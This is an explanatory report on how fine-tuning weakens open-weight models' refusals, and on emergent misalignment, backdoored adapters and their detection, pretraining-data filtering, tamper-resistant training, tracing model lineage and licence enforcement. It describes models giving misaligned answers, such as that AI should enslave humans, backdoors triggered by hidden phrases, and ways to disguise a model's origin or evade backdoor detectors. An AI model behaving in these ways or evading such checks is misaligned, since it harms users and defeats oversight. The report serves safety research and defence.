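Anyone who has a model's weights can deliberately remove its refusal training at low cost. Most people who train adapters probably don't want to do this. They want a model that answers customers or summarises medical notes and otherwise behaves as before, but the training may accidentally remove some of its refusals.

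### Losing refusals by accident

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5. The share with the worst rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

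Newer models have the same weakness, but its size varies greatly. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, trained adapters on harmless data for four models and measured how often each refused harmful requests from seven test sets. Of the 16 adapted models, 15 refused less often than before. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

| Model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
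|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. But the same kind of data can affect two models very differently. Training on code almost eliminated refusals in the smaller Llama model but hardly changed them in Qwen.

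Safety is just as uneven among models already in use. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, and found that many improved on some safety tests but got worse on others. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that, among medical models, UltraMedical was safer than its base model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs.

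Customer support is one of the most common uses of fine-tuning. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, training several models on 5,000 real messages about bookings reduced the share of harmful requests they firmly refused from 42.6% to less than 10%. The drop was largest when the messages contained personal information, some of which the models leaked in their harmful answers.

The language of the training data also affects how well safeguards survive. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* covers nine languages and finds that compliance with harmful requests rose fourfold in some settings, depending on both the training language and the test language. Someone who adapts a model for a small language and tests its safety only in English could miss such an increase.

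### Why refusals are fragile

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fine-tuned model can still recognise a harmful request, but that fine-tuning disrupts the final layers, which turn that recognition into a refusal. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 75.4% of test requests, up from 6.2%. When the researchers decoded the model's intermediate results layer by layer, they found that the signal for refusing still grew through the middle layers, but the signal for complying now overtook it.

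Copying the final layer's result from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 97% of its original preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the final layer's result almost completely determines the next word. A better argument is that ten examples of refusals brought the rate of harmful answers back to zero, which would be surprising if the model had forgotten what a harmful request looks like.

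Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards more than general damage to the weights would. In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), a fine-tune of Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model, raised the rate of harmful answers in Korean by 14.1 percentage points, while random weight changes of the same size made no detectable difference. A fine-tune can also weaken refusals while succeeding at its task. Training on news summaries made the model better at summarising but raised the rate by 4.5 points.

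Adapters usually weaken safeguards less than full fine-tuning does, which fits Biderman and colleagues' finding that models trained with adapters forget less. With an adapter trained on the same 100 examples, Llama gave harmful answers 2.4% of the time, less often than before training. With 5,000 examples the rate reached 44.8%, although the model kept nearly all of its general knowledge. Qwen2.5 7B's rate reached only 9.1% with an adapter, up from 7.3%.

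Guo and colleagues' results for full fine-tuning probably overstate what happens in careful use, because few people would knowingly deploy a model that performed so poorly. After training on 5,000 examples, the fully fine-tuned Llama scored 28% on a general-knowledge test where guessing would score 25%.

### How much safety does careful fine-tuning cost?

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council tried to fine-tune models as a competent user would. They ran the study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. They trained adapters for four models, checked accuracy on the intended task after each of five training passes, and sent every version 1,840 unsafe requests.

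Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes, then less common. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended with harmful-answer rates close to their starting rates. Llama 3.1 8B began with 5.1% harmful answers, and its most accurate version gave 6.9% after training on maths and 3.6% after training on science. Seth and colleagues trained for only one pass, which may explain part of the disagreement. They also counted refusals, and a model can respond safely to a harmful request without refusing, for example by explaining the dangers.

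Automatic judges make mistakes as well. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B to answer multiple-choice science questions with a single letter, and it began answering safety questions with single letters too. The judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe, giving the model a harmfulness rate of 48.7%. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) finds that even changing how randomly a model picks its words can substantially change the result.

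General tests can also miss the risk that matters most in a particular job. Seth and colleagues describe a model fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but the share of its answers that justified lending decisions by characteristics such as sex or religion rose from 66.7%, already too high for this work, to 95.8%.

Fine-tuning can accidentally remove a model's refusals, and the extent of the loss varies. A safety test of the base model is therefore poor evidence about any particular derivative, and whoever fine-tunes a model needs to test the result in the language and subject where people will use it.

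### What reduces the loss

The fine-tuning method and the base model both affect how much safety survives. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) compared 235 fine-tuned versions of four models. Low-rank adapters were generally safer than methods that train artificial prompt tokens instead of changing the weights. Llama 3 8B stayed fairly stable, while Gemma 7B lost the most safety.

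People can also include refusals in the training data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 safety examples into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 21.8% instead of 31.8%. Using 1,000 examples was no better, and the rate never returned to the original 5.5%. Guo and colleagues had more success adding the safety examples after fine-tuning. Fifty were enough to restore refusals, even in a model fine-tuned on 5,000 ordinary examples.

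Another repair uses the arithmetic of merging. Seth and colleagues gave an original model extra safety training and added the resulting task vector to a fine-tuned model. This raised the refusal rate of the Llama model trained on law from 51.9% to 72.8%. Redoing the fine-tuning with a method that protects refusals gave 93.6%, above the original model's 80.3%. A very high refusal rate isn't necessarily good, because a model that refuses everything would score 100%. One repair they tried reduced a model's score on school maths to zero.

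SafeLoRA has similar trade-offs. It adjusts an adapter after training to keep it closer to the direction of the original safety training. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, it cut harmful answers after maths training from 6.9% to 3.2% and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On science questions, accuracy fell by at least four points, and for Qwen3 8B, SafeLoRA made both accuracy and safety worse.

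All of these measures work only if the person fine-tuning the model cooperates, so they suit a hospital or bank that wants to keep the refusals.

### Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour

A model that has lost its refusals gives harmful answers only when someone asks for them. In 2025 researchers described a different problem, emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad answers in one narrow area makes it behave badly in unrelated areas.

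In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming examples. In each one, the user asked for ordinary code and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

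When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the same kind of answer produced almost no misalignment, so the flawed code alone was not the cause. The misalignment seems to have arisen because the original answers looked like the work of someone willing to harm the user. The misaligned model also still refused many harmful requests, so it had not simply lost its refusal training.

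Turner, Soligo and colleagues made the effect stronger and easier to study in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained open-weight models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and 99% were coherent. The effect appeared in models with as few as 500 million weights.

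A wide range of bad behaviour also appeared when researchers trained a single rank-1 adapter on one matrix of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. The adapter has fewer than 20,000 numbers, far too few to describe all that behaviour, so it must mostly bring out something the base model had already learned.

One proposed explanation is that a model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones, and that training it on bad advice in one area makes it more likely to imitate the malicious ones everywhere. OpenAI researchers found internal signals associated with such characters. These signals became stronger after narrow training, and weakening them reduced the misbehaviour. Another explanation is that "give bad advice" is a simpler rule to learn than "give bad advice only about medicine", so the model learns the broader rule first.

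*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) adds some support to both ideas. The model's internal responses to a question before narrow training helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. Training also shifted these internal responses in similar directions for unrelated questions and training questions. The researchers tried different training schedules to find a version that learned the narrow task without the broad misbehaviour, but had little success.

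The damage may be reversible. The OpenAI researchers restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples. But in one example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), further harmless training only lowered the misalignment score of an answer about a picture from 95 to 55. Someone who trains an adapter on customer messages or old advice columns should therefore check the data for bad answers and test the model on subjects the data doesn't cover.

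### Hidden behaviour in shared adapters

An adapter's maker can also deliberately hide a backdoor, harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Without the trigger, the adapter works as advertised.

A user who tries the adapter before relying on it will catch obvious faults but is unlikely to guess a backdoor's trigger. Qi and colleagues tested a backdoored model on a set of harmful requests, and it gave the worst kind of answer 4.2% of the time. When they added the trigger to the same requests, the rate was 63.3%.

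Platforms such as Hugging Face scan uploaded files for malicious software. Many adapters also use a file format that holds only numbers, so opening the file can't run a hidden program. These measures protect the user's computer, but they don't show how an adapter will change the model's behavior.

Researchers have started to look for backdoors in an adapter's weights. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, calculate five statistics for an adapter's correction to each of four types of attention matrix. A simple classifier uses these 20 numbers to separate harmful adapters from harmless ones, and it made no mistakes on unseen adapters for three small models. The method doesn't require running the model or knowing the trigger, so a platform could apply it to every upload.

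A detector that scores perfectly on a research test may do worse on a public platform, where people may build backdoors in ways the test didn't cover. Even a small error rate would create a lot of work. Suppose 100 of 100,000 adapters have backdoors, and a detector catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless adapters. It would flag 99 dangerous adapters and 999 harmless ones, and someone would have to examine all 1,098.

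*LoRAScan* (2026) describes a tool that detects backdoors while an adapter is in use. A backdoor's trigger tends to cause an unusual spike in the few numbers that the adapter's A matrix outputs. The detector monitors 5% of the places where the adapter acts and rejects inputs that cause such spikes. The paper warns that attackers might train adapters to avoid the spikes. Merging an adapter into the base model can also dilute the signs of a backdoor, so users should screen adapters before merging them.

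### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, which is why a little further training can expose it again. Filtering the pretraining data is an attempt to make sure the knowledge was never there. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with biology that could be relevant to weapons. They worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Their full filter works in two stages:

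1. A language model lists key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject. Software then searches every training document for those terms. About 92% of pretraining documents don't contain enough of them to need further checks.
2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, reads the remaining documents and removes those it judges to be on the unwanted subject.

A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document that the first stage flags, about 8% of the pretraining data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

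The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without filtering. They then tested the models on harmless questions that indicate whether a model has knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of the test, in which they could not compare the possible answers. The researchers saw no loss on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology.

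The filtered models also resisted later training on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier methods had withstood. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text.

This fits the earlier evidence that adapters can easily change a model's behaviour but are poorly suited to adding large bodies of knowledge. The computing is cheap, since one of these training runs took about 17 hours on two H200 cards, or about $170 at Hugging Face's price. The data is harder to get. The documents and test questions used in this research cost more than $200,000 to produce. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be an attacker's main obstacle, but nobody has measured how large that obstacle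 would be.

#### Where filtering fails

Filtered models can still use information they are given, and they did well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using such passages, but none of the combined defences worked when the researchers also fine-tuned the model. An AI agent with a search tool could find the missing information by itself, although a person could search for it too.

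Filtering training data also seems to keep facts out of a model better than attitudes. A model needs precise knowledge to answer a virology question, and only a few documents contain that knowledge, but it can insult someone or agree to a harmful request without knowing anything special. Models trained on data without toxic text have not been consistently harder to misuse, and some were easier to manipulate with prompts.

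The experiment used small models that had not been trained as chatbots, and it tested them with multiple-choice questions, which are a limited measure of what someone could do in a laboratory. Larger models may also infer missing facts from related ones. Developers have begun to use filtering anyway, as OpenAI did for the gpt-oss models that it put through worst-case tests. Bengio and colleagues describe how well safeguards for open-weight models work in practice as a key gap in the evidence.

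### Training a model to resist changes

Tamper-resistant training is meant to keep refusals and other safeguards working after someone changes the weights. Some methods simulate harmful fine-tuning during safety training to find weights from which such fine-tuning makes little progress. If this worked, developers could publish capable models without having to remove useful knowledge.

Developers of these methods have often reported resistance to thousands of steps of harmful training, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts the best results for removing unwanted abilities at several hundred steps when other researchers do the testing. This is probably because developers test their methods against the attacks they anticipated.

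*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison so far, tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences, against nine kinds of modification. It scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly the model complied, and counted only modified models that kept at least 90% of their original score on a general test. Every model reached at least 0.74 under the most effective modification. Models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as vulnerable in limited tests.

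The best defended model in that group, a version of Llama 3 8B, was only slightly safer. The defence lowered its worst score from 0.88 to 0.76, but also cut its accuracy on the general test from about 45% to 18% before anyone had tampered with it. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood all the modifications while preserving the model's abilities.

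Some defences helped against weaker attacks. One called Booster reduced Qwen3 8B's harmfulness score after a mild attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but failed against a stronger one. Another, CRL, reduced the average harm after well-meant fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. Such methods may be worth using to prevent accidents, even though they don't stop a determined attacker. *TamperBench* did not test models with filtered pretraining data, so its results don't contradict those of *Deep Ignorance*.

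### Which safeguards last

A developer that publishes weights can expect the model's refusals to keep protecting people who use it unchanged and some who adapt it carefully, but not to survive every well-meant adapter or any serious attempt to remove them. The most durable safeguard researchers have demonstrated is a model that lacks the relevant knowledge, but they have shown this for only one subject, in small models, and it works only when nobody supplies the information.

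Filtering is therefore more promising for biological weapons than for the other harms in this debate. The knowledge needed to attack computers overlaps heavily with ordinary programming and with the skills that defenders need, so removing it would also make the model less useful. Filtering can't prevent deepfakes, because adapters supply the faces. For these harms, no safeguard inside the weights yet gives much lasting protection, so more depends on whether the developer publishes the weights and on what other people can do afterwards.

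## Can a modified model be traced to its source?

When researchers find a flaw in a base model, people who use its derivatives need to know that their models may have the same flaw. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that attack prompts developed against a base model work better on its fine-tunes than prompts developed against unrelated models.

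Investigators also need to work in the other direction, from a harmful derivative to the person who made it. This is harder, partly because accusing a person requires much stronger evidence than listing models that may have inherited a flaw. Such a list is useful even if some entries are wrong, since users of those models can test for the flaw.

### What uploaders record

Most public information about a model's ancestry comes from the base_model tag on Hugging Face. The uploader enters the name of the model they started from, or several names for a merge. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the platform then infers the type of derivative unless the uploader specifies it. The tag is optional, and Ogawa and colleagues point out that no mechanism checks whether it is correct. Hugging Face staff sometimes propose missing tags manually, as davanstrien did in *Add base_model metadata*, and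 the uploader accepted that proposal.

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face named a parent model. Some of the others must be originals with no parent to name, so the share that name a parent is higher among derivatives alone, but nobody knows how much higher.

An adapter's maker has a practical reason to name the base model, because nobody can use the adapter without that model. A full fine-tune or a merge runs by itself, so people can use it even if its maker doesn't name the base model. Practitioners rarely trace a model's ancestry, and *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) attributes this to incomplete documentation rather than lack of interest.

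Tags can also be wrong or out of date. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues found ordinary models labelled as quantized and quantized models without the label. Of 33,870 models listed as the source of other models, 1,612 no longer existed on the platform. One was the original release of Stable Diffusion 1.5 by the company Runway. The deletion of that release left 3,038 broken references.

The model card, a page of text that describes a model, sometimes identifies the source. Cards have become more common. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) found cards for 42.8% of models in October 2022, and Laufer and colleagues found them for 67% in 2025. But a derivative's card is about half as long as its parent's. Automatically generated cards mostly belong to fine-tunes and adapters, which suggests that training software writes them. That software could at least record which model it loaded.

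Model cards often don't name a model's immediate parent. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, examined more than 800,000 models and found that about 60% had no card or one with no useful information about ancestry. After reading 500 cards by hand, they estimated that fewer than half of the remaining models named their immediate parent, and many cards named only the original base model. By this estimate, at most about one model in five had a card that named its parent.

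Software can sometimes identify a modified model's base model from its model card. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) describes a simple program that lists the model names in a card in the order they appear. The list included the right base model in 54.3% of 2,055 test cases, and in nearly all of those it came first. All of the tested models had a known base, so the program would probably do worse on less carefully documented models.

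Configuration files, which list settings such as the number of layers, also contain clues. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) used these files to predict missing labels, such as whether a model is a fine-tune or a merge, for 167,089 language models. This raised the number of chains of derivation they could trace from 31,795 to 131,788. The added labels are predictions, though, and they describe how someone made a model from a known parent, so they don't identify an unknown parent.

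### How ancestry shows in the weights

If the documentation is missing, an investigator can compare the weights themselves. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen developed a method called MoTHer that does this in four steps:

1. It measures the distance between the weights of every pair of models and groups nearby models into families. Fine-tunes stay close to their parent, while models that developers trained independently are far apart, even if they have the same architecture.
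2. Within each family, it looks for the closest pairs, which are probably parent and child. For adapters, it uses the rank of the difference between the two models instead of the ordinary distance.
3. It estimates which model in each pair came first.
4. It picks the family tree with the smallest total distance, adding a penalty for any link that seems to run from child to parent.

A small example shows what the first two steps measure. Suppose one matrix of the parent model is

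W = [2 0 1; 1 3 0; 0 1 2]

where a semicolon starts a new row. Three other models have a matrix of the same shape. Someone made the first by merging a rank-1 adapter into W and the second by full fine-tuning, while the third is unrelated. Subtracting W from each gives:

| Model | Difference from W | Rank | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged adapter | [0.1 0 −0.1; 0.2 0 −0.2; 0 0 0] | 1 | 0.32 |
| Full fine-tune | [0.1 0 0; 0 −0.1 0.1; 0 0.1 0.1] | 3 | 0.22 |
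| Unrelated model | [−2 2 −2; 2 −4 1; 1 −1 −4] | 3 | 7.14 |

The size of a difference is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Every row of the adapter's difference is a multiple of (1, 0, −1), so its rank is 1. The other two differences both have rank 3, the highest possible here, so rank cannot distinguish the full fine-tune from the unrelated model. They can be distinguished by size, because the unrelated model's difference is more than 30 times as large as the full fine-tune's.

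The evidence is much stronger at realistic sizes. If someone merges a rank-16 adapter into a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the difference from the parent has a rank of at most 16 out of 4,096, which would almost never happen by chance. Two rank-16 siblings differ by a matrix of rank at most 32, so a model usually appears closer to its parent than to its siblings. Rounding adds tiny errors in every direction, so the software ignores directions in which the difference is below a threshold.

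This comparison works only with complete models, because a separate adapter file doesn't contain W. The dimensions of the adapter's matrices rule out some base models but may fit many others.

### Which model came first?

Reversing the order of subtraction changes only the signs of the difference between two models' weights, so its rank and size don't show which model is the parent. MoTHer instead uses kurtosis, which measures how much a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the average squared distance.

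For example, a set of eight weights with four at −1 and four at 1 has a mean of 0 and an average squared distance from the mean of 1. So does a set with one weight at −2, six at 0 and one at 2. The first set has a kurtosis of 1 and the second a kurtosis of 4, because all of the second set's variation comes from two extreme weights.

In the researchers' tests, kurtosis rose during broad pretraining and fell during specialised fine-tuning. In a family of fine-tunes, the model with the higher kurtosis is therefore probably the parent. No firm theory explains this pattern, and applying it requires knowing which kind of training took place.

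Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen tested MoTHer on more than 500 models, mostly image classifiers that they had fine-tuned themselves. It found the right parent for every model when the adapters had different ranks, for 96% when the ranks were the same, and for 94% of full fine-tunes. It also identified all but one of the links among five versions of Stable Diffusion. For a family with five generations, accuracy fell to 79%.

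### The model atlas

Public collections are messier than these test families. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues proposed an atlas of all public models, a graph in which each point is a model and each arrow leads from a parent to a child. They started with the links that uploaders had recorded and then developed rules for inferring the missing ones:

- A parent is older than its child. Upload dates fit this rule for 99.73% of more than 400,000 recorded pairs.
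- Quantized copies have no children, which was true of 99.41% of them. The method treats exact duplicates the same way.
- If models with similar weights also have similar upload dates, they are probably successive saves from one training run, and the method links them in a chain. Otherwise they are probably separate experiments with the same parent.
- A merge can have several parents, which the method takes from the model card when the card names them.

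To save time, the method compares only 100 neurons from each model. It identified far more parents than MoTHer did on three public families:

| Family | Atlas method | MoTHer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 79% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80% | 19% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 85% | 51% |

MoTHer's much lower scores here show that results on tidy, purpose-built model families reveal little about performance on public ones. Removing the rule about quantized copies reduced accuracy most for the Llama family, to 37%.

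The test still left out much of the difficulty of tracing models in practice. The researchers kept at most three childless models per parent to limit their downloads to hundreds of models. They also checked the answers against recorded links, so they could not measure accuracy on undocumented models. Errors also add up over several generations. If each link has an 80% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a chain of three links is entirely right only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

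### Testing a suspected parent

A developer who suspects that a particular model is an unacknowledged copy needs to test only one link. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, combine the weights with the models' answers. They first build a third model from the difference between the suspected parent P and child C:

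third model = S + P − C

One test of whether model C was fine-tuned from model P uses a third model, S, which is the set of weights from which P's own training started. S is meant to represent the knowledge that fine-tuning changed or removed. The researchers give all three models the same 300 prompts, collect five answers to each prompt from each model, and convert the answers into lists of numbers. A small neural network then combines C's list with S's. If C came from P, the result should resemble P's list.

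Tests of the method covered 27 public derivatives of Llama 3.1 8B and 51 of Qwen2.5 1.5B. The method recognised 97% of true Llama pairs and wrongly accepted 2% of false ones. For Qwen the figures were 99% and 1%, and results for four other families were similar. This is accurate enough to support a specific suspicion, but at a 2% false-positive rate, a search through 100,000 unrelated models would produce about 2,000 false matches.

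A model's similarity to its ancestors weakens with each generation. Among image classifiers, typical similarity scores were 0.83 to 0.88 for a parent, 0.54 to 0.57 for a grandparent and 0.39 to 0.45 for a great-grandparent, while unrelated models mostly scored below 0.2. Deleting a large share of the weights made ancestry much harder to detect in language models and image generators, but it also damaged the models.

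### Tracing a model without its weights

Some derivatives are available only through a company's service. Ogawa and colleagues designed TRACE for such cases. The method needs only the probabilities that a model assigns to given pieces of text. Fine-tuning raises the probabilities a model assigns to its training examples, and models derived from it tend to keep the increase.

Suppose someone trains a model first on maths and then on translation. The final model improves on its parent only in translation, say by 0.5, but improves on its grandparent by 0.5 in translation and 0.6 in maths. TRACE scores each candidate parent by taking the largest improvement and subtracting either the second-largest improvement or the largest decline, whichever is greater. The true parent scores 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, while the grandparent scores 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. A sibling also scores poorly, because the model will be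 better at its own task but worse at the sibling's.

The researchers built 25 small family trees of seven or nine models each. The main version of TRACE found the right parent 74% of the time when it could use the training examples, and 56% with similar examples that were not in the training data. Always guessing the base model as the parent was right 32% of the time. On trees built from Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy without the training examples was 23%, worse than that guess.

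TRACE also assumes that the investigator knows the original model, has every model in the family and can list every task used to train them. These conditions might hold when a company checks a contractor's work, but they rarely hold on a public platform. For open-weight models, comparing weights is a better choice. On the same 25 trees, a simple weight comparison identified every parent-child pair, but not which model was the parent.

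### What hides a model's ancestry

**Merging.** A merged model has several parents, so it does not fit into a family tree, and TRACE excludes merges. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen averaged pairs of unrelated image models, fine-tuned the results and identified both parents every time. Public merges are probably harder to trace, because they often combine several fine-tunes of the same base model, which already resemble one another. Popular merging tools list the parents in the model card, but the maker can delete the list.

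Quantization introduces rounding errors that are small compared with the weights, so a quantized model still resembles its family. When half of the models in one test were stored at eight bits per weight, MoTHer's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. But rounding to four bits can change the weights more than an adapter did, which would hide the adapter's low-rank difference. Quantization also produces many near-identical copies of a model, any of which might look like the parent.

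**Training on another model's outputs.** Someone can train a model from one family on the answers of a model from another. The trained model inherits behaviour but no weights, and its base_model tag can truthfully name its own family without mentioning the source of the answers. Shang and colleagues tried to detect such copying in image classifiers. They recognised 76% of copies that were 65% accurate, but only 36% of copies that were 49% accurate. Even the better copies were much less accurate than the original, which scored 90%.

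Someone can disguise a model's origin by shuffling the neurons inside a layer and adjusting the neighbouring matrices to match. Because the order of the neurons is arbitrary, the model behaves identically, but its matrices are very different. Subtracting one model's matrices from the other's would then make the two look unrelated, unless the investigator first matched up the neurons.

**Private copies.** If someone fine-tunes a model five times and publishes only the last version, a comparison can find its nearest public ancestor but not the four versions in between, because outsiders can't compare models that were never published.

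### Why the parent does not identify the maker

Even a perfect match to a source model may reveal little about who made the modified one. More than 170,000 public models descend from Qwen, and anyone who downloaded Qwen could have made another. A match to an obscure fine-tune narrows the search more, but only to people who could have obtained it.

A developer can hide a watermark in a model's weights before release. If the mark survives fine-tuning, it can help prove that a derivative came from that model, but it cannot show who did the fine-tuning, because every downloaded copy contains the same mark.

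The account that uploaded a model is a better lead, although its name may be a pseudonym and its owner may have reposted someone else's file. To identify the maker, an investigator usually needs records from outside the model, such as a hosting platform's account data or a training service's payment details. Someone who trains an adapter on their own computer and shares it privately may leave neither kind of record.

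## Can licences, hosting platforms and laws reach those who modify models?

Tracing a harmful adapter to its maker helps only if the maker has broken an enforceable rule. Developers can attach conditions to a model's licence, hosting platforms can delete files and close accounts, and governments can fine or imprison people. All three have influenced some people who modify models, but they tend to work best on companies and people who share their work openly.

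### What licences require of derivatives

A permissive licence allows almost any use. The MIT licence only requires people who pass on copies to keep the copyright notice, and Apache 2.0 also requires them to mark the files they changed. Someone who makes an adapter for a model under such a licence therefore has no use restrictions to pass on.

Other licences restrict use. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) incorporates a policy that lists forbidden uses. Anyone who distributes a derivative must include a copy of the agreement, display the words "Built with Llama" and begin the model's name with "Llama". The naming rule also applies to models trained on Llama's outputs. These models contain none of Llama's weights and are hard to trace by other means.

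Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover its older Gemma models, are stricter about redistribution. Anyone who shares a derivative must include Google's restrictions as an enforceable term in their agreement with the recipient. Recipients who share the model further must do the same, so in theory the restrictions apply to every later version. The OpenRAIL licences, including the one for the original Stable Diffusion, work in a similar way.

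Meta and Google can terminate the licence of anyone who breaks the terms, and that person must then delete the model. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but it has no practical way to restrict a copy on somebody's own computer.

Licences that restrict use are common, but most models do not have them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 17.8% of the models it examined had customised licences that restricted use, and another 3.4% were Gemma models under Google's separate policy.

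Some developers have since dropped their restrictions. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced that the new generation of models would use Apache 2.0, partly because developers already understand its terms. DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion went from a restrictive licence to an open one and back, and attributes such changes to uncertainty about clauses that nobody has standardised or tested in court.

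The newest restrictions are mostly about money. According to the Chinese news article *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (周一笑, 2026), Moonshot still lets people download and modify Kimi K3 and sell products based on it. But a company that sells access to the model or a service for fine-tuning it needs a separate agreement if its total revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 months. Because revenue from all sources counts, a cloud company with $10 billion in revenue would need an agreement from its first day of hosting Kimi, while a start-up that earns $19 million a year entirely from hosting it would not.

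Alibaba has put a similar limit on its largest model, Qwen3.8-Max, but kept Apache 2.0 for Qwen3.8-27B, the model that Hugging Face and RadixArk adapted. *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (Dina, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs thinks Chinese developers could start charging cloud platforms for hosting their models. These terms hardly affect someone who trains an adapter at home, and they were not written to prevent misuse.

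### How restrictions disappear

Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of parents and children on Hugging Face. Of 320,065 pairs, 14.98% had different licences, or about 48,000 pairs. If people changed licences at random, about as many models would move from Apache 2.0 to Gemma's terms as the other way. Instead, most changes went in one direction. A single ranking of 20 common licences, with Gemma's terms first and various Creative Commons and copyleft licences near the end, correctly gave the direction of 84% of the changes. (Copyleft licences let people modify a work but require them to share the result under the same terms.)

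When derivatives of Gemma models dropped Google's terms, they most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT. Google forbids using the older Gemma models to produce pornography, for example, but someone who downloads a derivative labelled "MIT" will see no such rule. Some derivatives of models under non-commercial Creative Commons licences also had licences that allowed commercial use.

Restrictions disappear even more often when programmers build a model into an application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed popular models into software on GitHub, a code-sharing site. In 35.5% of the links between a model and an application, programmers had replaced restrictive terms with a permissive licence.

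*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, uses a different sample and traces 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application. Permissive licences stayed in place through the whole chain 95.1% of the time. Licences written specifically for AI models, such as OpenRAIL and Llama's, stayed in place in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. For example, of the 321 applications with a recognisable licence that used StarCoder, a model that writes code, 314 did not keep its licence category.

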